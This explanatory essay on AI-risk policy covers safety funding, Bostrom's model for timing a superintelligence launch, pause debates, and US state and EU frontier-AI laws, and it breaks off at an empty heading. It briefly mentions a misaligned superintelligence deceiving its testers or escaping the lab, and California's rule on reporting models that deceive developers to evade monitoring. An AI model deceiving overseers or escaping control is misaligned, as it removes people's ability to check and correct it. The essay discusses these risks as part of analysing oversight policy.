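Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that prevention matters because extinction would deprive an enormous number of future people of good lives. Shulman and Thornley share this concern but think the argument would justify too much sacrifice. If the loss is overwhelming, almost anything we could give up today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that believed this might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilization. It would raise taxes and cut Social Security and medical care to pay for these projects, and voters would remove it from office.

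Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to press governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, plus whatever citizens are willing to pay to benefit the future. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

They believe this restraint would sacrifice little safety, since the best measures pass the ordinary test anyway and later measures reduce risk less once the earlier ones are in place. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered virus escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escaped virus ends civilization, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of escape cut the total to 0.5 percent. An early-warning system that halves the chance that an escaped virus ends civilization would cut the total by 0.5 percentage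 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points after the laboratory reforms.

The reasoning is less convincing for AI because it assumes that the measures too expensive to pass the test are also weak. A halt to frontier development might be both the most expensive measure and the most effective. Some slowdowns could also pass the test. A slowdown that cost 1 percent of GDP for one year would only need to lower the risk by about 0.01 percentage points to break even. For someone who thinks the total risk is 10 percent, that means reducing it by a thousandth.

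### What the world spends now

Private donors spend far less than the sums in Jones's table. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, lists thirteen funders that gave a total of about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from Coefficient Giving, whose $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks. The list also counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The total was about $9 million in 2017, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

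The list leaves out companies' own safety teams and most public money, which overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. Few companies say what their safety teams cost. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" compared with spending on more powerful models. Even if the true total were five times Manifund's figure, it would be about 3 percent of $310 billion, which is 1 percent of American GDP. The five largest technology companies will invest roughly 400 times as much in 2026 as the listed donors will give.

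Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend on prevention is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He is probably correct, though a break-even calculation supports this better than his model does. Another $2 billion a year would break even if it lowered the risk by one chance in 1.65 million.

It is unclear whether the field could use $310 billion. Spending would have to triple every year for almost five years to reach that amount from Manifund's figure. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving began looking for people to found new safety organizations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million, which suggests that organizations able to use large grants are scarcer than the money. Small projects, however, are short of money. One $1 million funding round in 2026 drew 581 applications and funded 33.

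### Whether research can replace slowing down

Paying for research is the least disruptive of the serious options. Taxpayers would notice a bill of 1 percent of GDP, but the spending wouldn't delay new drugs or leave data centers empty. Spending at today's level, or even ten times that, would have too small an effect on the economy to measure.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, divides prevention into two kinds in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). A government can build defenses, such as alignment research and testing, or it can restrain the growth of dangerous capabilities. The danger rises when capabilities grow much faster than defenses. Funding research strengthens defenses but doesn't slow capabilities, and Leigh thinks slowing recursive self-improvement could be worth a modest delay.

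Having more time reduces the risk even in Jones's model, where the risk depends only on total spending. If the danger is five years away, the best policy leaves a risk of 0.78 percent. If it is twenty years away, the best policy leaves a risk of 0.62 percent and spends less each year. Time matters more in real research. Hiring ten times as many people won't make a project go ten times as fast, because one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, and nobody can study the flaws of a model that doesn't exist yet.

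Developers also have to use what the researchers find. A method that makes a model safer but slower or less capable puts the first company to adopt it at a disadvantage. Jones describes the situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each laboratory thinks that holding back alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic's filing for its share sale in October 2026 fits this description. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Public money can reduce the disadvantage by making safe methods cheaper, but it doesn't remove it.

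A large enough safety program would slow AI somewhat, even if nobody intended it to. With $310 billion a year, it would compete for the same chips and engineers as the companies building new models. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, which would slow development by design. Lashkari doubts that paying for safety can be separated from slowing AI at all, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI gets built.

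Research can replace a slowdown only if funding can solve the remaining problems before dangerous models arrive, and if companies then adopt the solutions at their own expense. Doubting either condition is a reason to want a slowdown, but not to spend less on research, because a pause achieves little unless trained researchers are ready to use it.

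## What does delay cost people now alive? Nick Bostrom's calculation

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and old age. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience, argues that anyone who proposes a pause has to count those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he looks for the launch date that would give people now alive the highest life expectancy, assuming that a safe superintelligence could cure most diseases and reverse aging.

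Some critics compare building the technology to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery because the patient, unlike a roulette player, is already dying.

### Launching now or never

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the median age. Superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, giving them around 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

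(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97.1 percent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the limit would be 33.3 percent.

Jones's limit was 29 percent for a halved death rate. Bostrom's is higher mainly because he assumes that medicine would cut the death rate by 97 percent, and because he does not yet discount later years. His 97.1 percent is a break-even point, not a risk he recommends taking. He calculated it by comparing launching today with never launching, but people could also wait until the risk is lower.

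### Choosing a date

Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. Safety work shrinks the risk of catastrophe from its starting level *p*₀ at a rate *r*, so after *t* years it is *p* = *p*₀ × exp(−*rt*). (For a fall of 10 percent a year, *r* is 0.105.) A launch after *t* years gives an expected remaining life of

(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*) / *m*₁

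The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. Bostrom solves for the best *t*. His solution amounts to waiting until the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work lowers the risk by 10 percent a year, this limit is 19 percent. Another year of waiting gains more life through safety than it loses through deaths only while the risk is above the limit. The table shows the limit for several rates of progress, along with the delays Bostrom calculates to be best for different starting risks.

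| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Delay if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | none | none | none | none | never launch |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

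Long delays make sense only when the danger is great and safety work is useful but slow. If the work goes very fast, a long wait is unnecessary.

The assumption of a constant 2.5 percent death rate tilts these results toward an early launch. It gives the right average of 40 remaining years but has too many people dying in the early years. It implies about 200 million deaths a year, while the actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Most people alive are fairly young and could wait ten years at little risk. With the real death rate in the formula, the limit for 10 percent progress drops from 19 percent to 6 percent, and a starting risk of 20 percent justifies waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. A starting risk of 5 percent would still justify launching at once. The error shrinks for delays of several decades, since people now alive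 will be older by then.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Discounting reduces the value of a very long life. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as 33, while 40 years count as 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, it grows from zero to 29 years.

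If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the 2.6-year delay falls to zero. Making that life a thousand times better would change little more, because nearly all the value already lies after the launch and depends on living to see it. A large enough improvement even reverses the effect of discounting, since impatient people then want the better life sooner.

Bostrom also allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately. He counts each additional year of life as worth less than the one before, using a curvature of 0.26 from research in health economics, and the delay in the same example comes to 1.1 years. This is a mild degree of caution. Someone this cautious would take the coin flip if winning multiplied their remaining life by about 2.6, but plenty of people with 40 good years left would surely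 still refuse.

### Why a late pause does more

A more detailed version of Bostrom's calculation separates the years before the system exists from a pause between finishing it and releasing it widely. Researchers can study only weaker models until the system exists, but they can then test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities for safety research. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system is finished. It then falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for almost four months, 25 percent for another year, then 5 percent and eventually 2 percent.

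On these numbers, a 16-month pause right after the system is finished cuts a 20 percent risk to about 10.5 percent. Sixteen extra months at the earlier stage would cut it only to 18.7 percent. People who decide that an early pause was pointless may also refuse a later one that would have helped more.

Suppose the system is five years away and the risk today is 50 percent. Ordinary safety work lowers the risk to 39 percent by the time the system is ready, and the best pause is then 16 months. Launching after that pause still has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because if people could also speed up the first five years, the best plan would be to skip them entirely and then pause for the same 16 months.

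In one version of Bostrom's model, test results can change the length of the pause. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests help somewhat. In the five-year scenario with an unknown starting risk, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent.

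Nobody has measured any of these rates of progress. If researchers learned as much from today's models as from the finished system, the argument for hurrying would fail. The late pause also depends on the system doing no harm before its release, but a misaligned superintelligence might deceive its testers or escape from the laboratory. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months, so a 16-month pause would probably need an agreement between rivals. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

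### Whose lives count

In a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and reached a very different conclusion, that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk. Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years. Launching a century later would lose one ten-thousandth of that future, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. Everyone now alive would be dead by the launch, but they are a tiny fraction of the people he counted.

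Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Without superintelligence, nearly all of these people will die within about a century, so a successful launch may be their only chance of a much longer life. Humanity as a whole could wait for centuries, because new generations replace the people who die.

The same rule for choosing a date therefore gives different answers. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs progress in safety against the risk of extinction from other causes, and ignores individual deaths. If that background risk is 0.1 percent a year and safety work lowers the AI risk by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the AI risk is about 1 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in Bostrom's basic model. Binder was still surprised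 at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who value their own survival should accept more risk.

In a reply to readers below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, one possible part of a more plausible ethics and says he would not endorse it on its own. Even a modest concern for later generations lowers the 19 percent limit considerably. It falls to about 10 percent if their survival matters as much in total as the long lives of everyone now alive, and to 2 percent or less if it matters ten times as much.

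One reader objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. This is a fair criticism of the simplest version, in which a 3 percent chance of success is enough to justify the gamble. Another reader defended the narrower view as close to what people care about. He pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. That may explain why governments spend so little on preventing extinction, but it doesn't show that governments are right to do so.

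### People who never agreed to the operation

A heart patient can refuse surgery, but most of the eight billion people at risk from a launch would have no say in it. When a reader complained that the paper leaves out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a calculation can inform a decision no matter who makes it, and that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process. His answer defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to go ahead, just as a surgeon who is sure an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

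Supporters of speed can reply that a pause also harms people without their consent. Someone with terminal cancer has not agreed to wait ten years for a cure. But most people distinguish between killing a person and failing to save one, and a launch that goes wrong would kill people who were in no danger.

The calculation also leaves out how gains and losses are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people would then pass the simple test, because the three survivors would live a total of 4,200 more years, compared with 4,000 for all hundred people without the launch. Hardly anyone would accept that trade as policy.

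The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. With 10 percent progress and a starting risk of 50 percent, someone with ten years left should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favors speed, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the idea that about 70 years of life is enough for anyone. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

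However, age doesn't determine a person's opinion. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Olle Häggström writes that he is 58 and might die in an AI disaster before he is 65, and he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### If the medicine falls short, or comes from elsewhere

No one has reversed aging in a human being, and 1,400 years is a guess about what a system that doesn't exist could do. Bostrom calls the figure conservative because it leaves out stranger possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers. By his calculation, even 20 extra years would justify a risk of up to 33 percent, but that is again the limit for launching now rather than never. When people can choose the date, smaller medical gains favor a much longer delay. With 20 extra years, a starting risk of 20 percent and 10 percent progress, the best delay in his basic model is almost 11 years, up from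 eight months.

Narrower AI might also provide much of the benefit, as it might in Jones's model. Bostrom doubts it would do so quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Superintelligent medicine would presumably face some of the same delays, yet in his models the death rate falls on the day of launch.

Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough from another source would change the answer. If a treatment were going to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, he says, waiting 50 years for a safer launch might do people no more harm than a ten-year wait does now. If death rates fell to his post-launch level as soon as the system was finished, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50 percent risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. Funding medical AI that cannot take control of anything therefore saves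 lives directly and also reduces the harm done by a pause.

### Would a pause ever end?

The number of deaths during a pause depends on how long it lasts, and Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. People might hesitate and keep putting off the launch. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good reason to wait another few decades, because a younger group would replace them by the time they grew old. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent indefinite delay, but a single dominant country or a world authority would have no competitors.

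*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, adds an economic reason against a pause. Wolajacy argues that recent progress depends on rapidly growing investment, which needs momentum and confident markets. A pause would scare investors away and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period with little money for the field, when AI would advance only through gradual improvements in computer chips. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk.

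Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear close to crazy. Grace co-founded AI Impacts, the group that surveyed AI researchers about extinction. She compares it to the fear of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out because he might never get warm again. She argues that if superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it, and she sees no reason to think they will be less able to decide than we are. She also thinks stopping too much AI would do far less harm than stopping too little.

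Grace is right that a delay lasting forever is unlikely, and wolajacy's own argument supports her. If computing halves in price every three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $10 million in 30 years, which a university or a small country could afford. Keeping everyone from trying would take a ban that never weakened. But even a 30-year delay would be bad for people now alive, because almost two billion people would die in that time at today's rate. Thirty years may seem a short wait to someone who cares mainly about future generations, but for a 60-year-old it would probably be no different from a permanent ban.

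The danger of getting stuck also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom worries least about a leading developer pausing while it is ahead, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He worries most about a strictly enforced global ban, such as the open-ended treaty that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose. Pacing, which slows development without stopping it, would probably frighten investors less than either. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) describes a company that stops developing more capable models, moves its staff to alignment and products instead of laying them off, and resumes training if its rivals don't stop too. That company would still have the staff and income to start again, so wolajacy's objection hardly applies to it, though its pause might also end before anyone had made the next model safe.

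## American state laws: from liability and shutdown duties to disclosure

Bostrom's late pause would probably need an agreement between rival governments, while American states have adopted much more modest measures. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut their models down and would have let the state sue them over disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The laws that California, New York and Illinois later adopted mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents. These laws cost little, partly because legislators removed the provisions that could have stopped a release.

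### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion additions or multiplications) and cost over $100 million. It concerned "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

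The bill would have required a developer to write a safety plan, including tests for these dangers, before training such a model. The developer would also have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the bill also placed duties on auditors and on companies that provide computing power. Those companies would have had to assess whether large customers meant to train a covered model, and be able to switch off the machines.

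Developers would not have needed official approval to release a model. They would have judged for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could then have sued for damages or an order to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

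Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent damage, but this incentive weakens as disasters get larger. A company worth $20 billion would lose everything in a $20 billion disaster and could lose no more in a $2 trillion one, and after human extinction no one would be left to collect damages. The court orders and the shutdown duty were therefore the more important parts of the bill for catastrophic risk, though even a full shutdown would not have reached stolen copies of a model.

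### The objections and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI argued that the bill would "stifle innovation and push talent out of California", as Linklaters' *A delicate balance* reports.

The bill posed a more specific problem for open-source developers, who publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) for anyone to download. They would also have had to consider the risk from modified copies. Responsibility would have passed to whoever modified the model only if the further training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If a criminal spent $10,000 removing the safeguards, the original developer might have been held responsible for any resulting harm.

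A cautious company would have stopped publishing its weights. Hardly any start-up could afford to train a model covered by the bill, but start-ups that build on free models would have lost them. Supporters could reply that nobody should publish a model that becomes dangerous after $10,000 of tampering, because nobody can recall it afterwards. This is a good reply for models that really have such abilities. The harm to start-ups would have come from losing models that turned out to be harmless but whose makers were unwilling to risk publishing them.

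According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, California legislators dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury from SB 1047 before it passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

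In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz does not believe that the governor really found the bill too narrow, and notes that Newsom had faced heavy lobbying. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later supports this suspicion, because that law has the same 10²⁶ threshold and also applies regardless of how people use a model. He could answer that covering the wrong models matters less when the duties are light, but that would mean his real objection to SB 1047 was to its duties.

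### How disclosure replaced prevention

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended more transparency from developers. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then based SB 53 on their report. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes a narrower bill that requires developers to publish their own safety rules but does not prescribe them. Business groups including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it.

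Even this milder bill lost several provisions before it passed. The July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, set fines of up to $10 million, and let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). It would also have required developers to publish their assessments of the dangers from models they use internally. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires no audits and caps fines at $1 million. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Developers send summaries of their internal assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. Whistleblower protection, which had extended to contractors, now covers only employees who work on the risk of safety incidents.

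SB 53 also defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did. The vetoed bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, whereas SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The same applies to a loss of control. The main exception covers the kind of early warning a state would most want. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

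New York also scaled back its RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the compromise that followed. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions and most of its duties but keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. It also creates a developer-funded office that can add reporting rules without a new law.

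Illinois brought back the yearly audit when it passed SB 315 in July 2026. It is the only one of the three states to require one (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws. Its Illinois column follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed text.

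| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Signed July 2026, audits from January 2028 |
| Models | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developer's revenue for full duties | Any | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
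| Size of disaster | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Public safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
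| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois auditor must be financially independent of the developer, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The developer can still insist that the auditor read sensitive documents on site and take no copies. A more serious limit is that the auditor checks whether the developer has published a plan and followed it, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year.

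New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), a bill from May, would add outside verification to the RAISE Act. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license AI auditors. A proposal in the Illinois General Assembly would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they met conditions that included publishing a safety plan. By contrast, under SB 1047 a safety plan would have been one of the things a court examined when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

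### What compliance costs

The official estimates for SB 53 cover only the state's own expenses, not what developers spend. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported in August 2025 that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster, which the bill also required, would cost another $2.5 million. These estimates are based on the July version of the bill, which gave the department more to do than the final law does.

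*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) estimates how many hours of work developers would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Will Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, gave a draft of the bill to several leading language models and used them to produce the estimates. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Rinehart describes the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee.

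That draft was stricter than the final law and required audits, so the estimate may be too high for New York today. But it counts only hours of work, so it leaves out auditors' fees, the computing power for safety tests, and any income a developer loses by releasing a model later. Guesses by language models are also weak evidence. Rinehart's earlier article, AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, warns that compliance cost estimates are "notoriously unreliable".

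The uncertainty hardly matters, because the costs are so small. At $500 an hour, closer to a law firm's rate than an engineer's salary, 2,810 hours cost $1.4 million. That is 0.28 percent of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold for the full set of duties, and 0.014 percent for a developer with revenue of $10 billion.

If ten developers each spent $1.4 million and California spent $2 million, the total would be $16 million. If all American lives are valued at $3.3 quadrillion, the laws would break even that year by lowering the chance of everyone dying by one in 200 million. If the true cost were a hundred times as high, they would have to lower it by one in two million.

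The low cost also suggests that the laws change little. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor of SB 53, told legislators that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This was a good argument for the bill because it meant the burden would be light, but the law adds no safety where developers were already doing what it requires. Its benefit comes from developers who would otherwise have done less, or would have stopped once competition became fiercer.

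Rinehart also argues that the real danger of AI-assisted weapons comes from access to the materials, which a law focused on models does not address. This argument has some merit for biological and chemical weapons but does not apply to loss of control. He also objects that safety work is shifting from the models to the filters and monitoring systems around them. The enacted laws largely avoid this problem because they let each developer choose its own safeguards.

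### What the laws do about a dangerous model

The laws make developers' voluntary safety promises enforceable. Before 2026, a developer could publish a safety plan and ignore it. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own plan or for lying about whether it has followed it.

The developer may still change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because a company can be fined only for breaking promises it has made, its lawyers have a reason to keep those promises vague. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" each danger, while California requires only an account of how the developer "approaches" it. The fines are too small to outweigh a strong commercial motive. The largest fine for a first violation is less than one day's sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which takes in about $1.4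 million a day.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. The developer must summarize the results in the report it publishes by the day of release, though it may omit details that would endanger the public. If its safety plan permits the release, the three laws don't forbid it, and no state agency can use them to block it. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general grounds to go to court.

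Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a first step that gathers evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development. This is the strongest argument for a disclosure law, because a few published warnings could persuade legislators to adopt stricter rules they would reject today. But the argument depends on warnings arriving well before a disaster, and most of the incidents developers must report involve someone who has already been hurt.

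The public will also learn about reported incidents late. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will not begin publishing anonymized yearly summaries until January 2027. New York's summaries start in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Until a state publishes its first summary, outsiders cannot tell from official figures how many incidents developers have reported there.

Models that a company keeps to itself receive even less scrutiny. A developer must publish the public report only when it gives outsiders access to a model. If a company uses a new model solely for its own research, it sends California a confidential summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months. Recursive self-improvement would probably begin with such a model, and three months could be a long time if AI were speeding up the research.

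### Whom the compute threshold misses

Legislators chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to avoid burdening small firms, and it does this well. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above the threshold while SB 53 was pending. Experts cited in the post estimate that such a training run costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. A developer that crosses the threshold but has revenue of $500 million or less only has to publish basic facts about its model, such as the release date and intended uses, and report incidents. Fines for failing to report them apply only to large developers.

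The same threshold could miss very capable models, because it measures the computing power used in training rather than what a model can do. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so a developer might build a frontier model without exceeding 10²⁶ operations.

Under all three laws, a model trained that way would not be a frontier model. The laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, so a developer cannot stay below it by training a model in stages. But the definitions do not mention the operations that a larger model uses to produce training data for a smaller one.

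A developer that makes even one model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer, and the definition sets no date on which that status ends. A large developer with one such model and several more efficient ones below the threshold would need a safety plan, but the plan would have to cover only the model above the threshold. The developer would not have to give the states risk summaries or incident reports for the others. A developer that had never crossed 10²⁶ would have no duties under these laws, however capable its models were. California's whistleblower rules are slightly broader, because they protect employees of a frontier developer who report dangers from any of its general-purpose models.

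Researchers had mostly worried that fixed thresholds would cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise their thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models. As computing gets cheaper, ordinary models will exceed a fixed threshold while efficient frontier models may stay below it, and raising the threshold would exclude more of the efficient ones. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had recommended that regulators update such thresholds and combine them with other measures.

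SB 1047 would not have solved this either. It let a state agency change the number of operations every year but kept the $100 million minimum, and a model that takes fewer than 10²⁶ operations would probably cost less than that. The July 2025 version of SB 53 might have, because it would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final law, the Department of Technology must send its first recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and the legislature must pass a new act to make any change.

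A threshold based on a developer's total yearly spending on AI research would cover efficient frontier models and still spare start-ups. It would also cover a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing. The revenue test currently exempts that laboratory from publishing a safety plan, even if it trains the world's most powerful model.

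## The European Union's AI Act and the pressure to relax it

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires more of frontier developers than the American disclosure laws do. In July 2026, after two years of complaints that the Act would hold back European innovation, the EU postponed a large part of it before it began to apply. The postponed rules mostly concern uses such as hiring and have little to do with catastrophic risk.

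### Two sets of duties

One set of rules depends on how people use an AI system. The European Commission's guide *AI Act* lists the uses that count as "high-risk", including software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Makers of such systems must control the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties protect individuals from unfair or unsafe decisions. A biased hiring tool can wrong thousands of applicants, but it would not cause human extinction. However, the list also includes safety components in critical infrastructure, where a failure could kill many people.

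The other set covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk, though the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can update the criteria without new legislation. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, so the Act deals with efficient frontier models better than the state laws do.

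### What a frontier developer has to do

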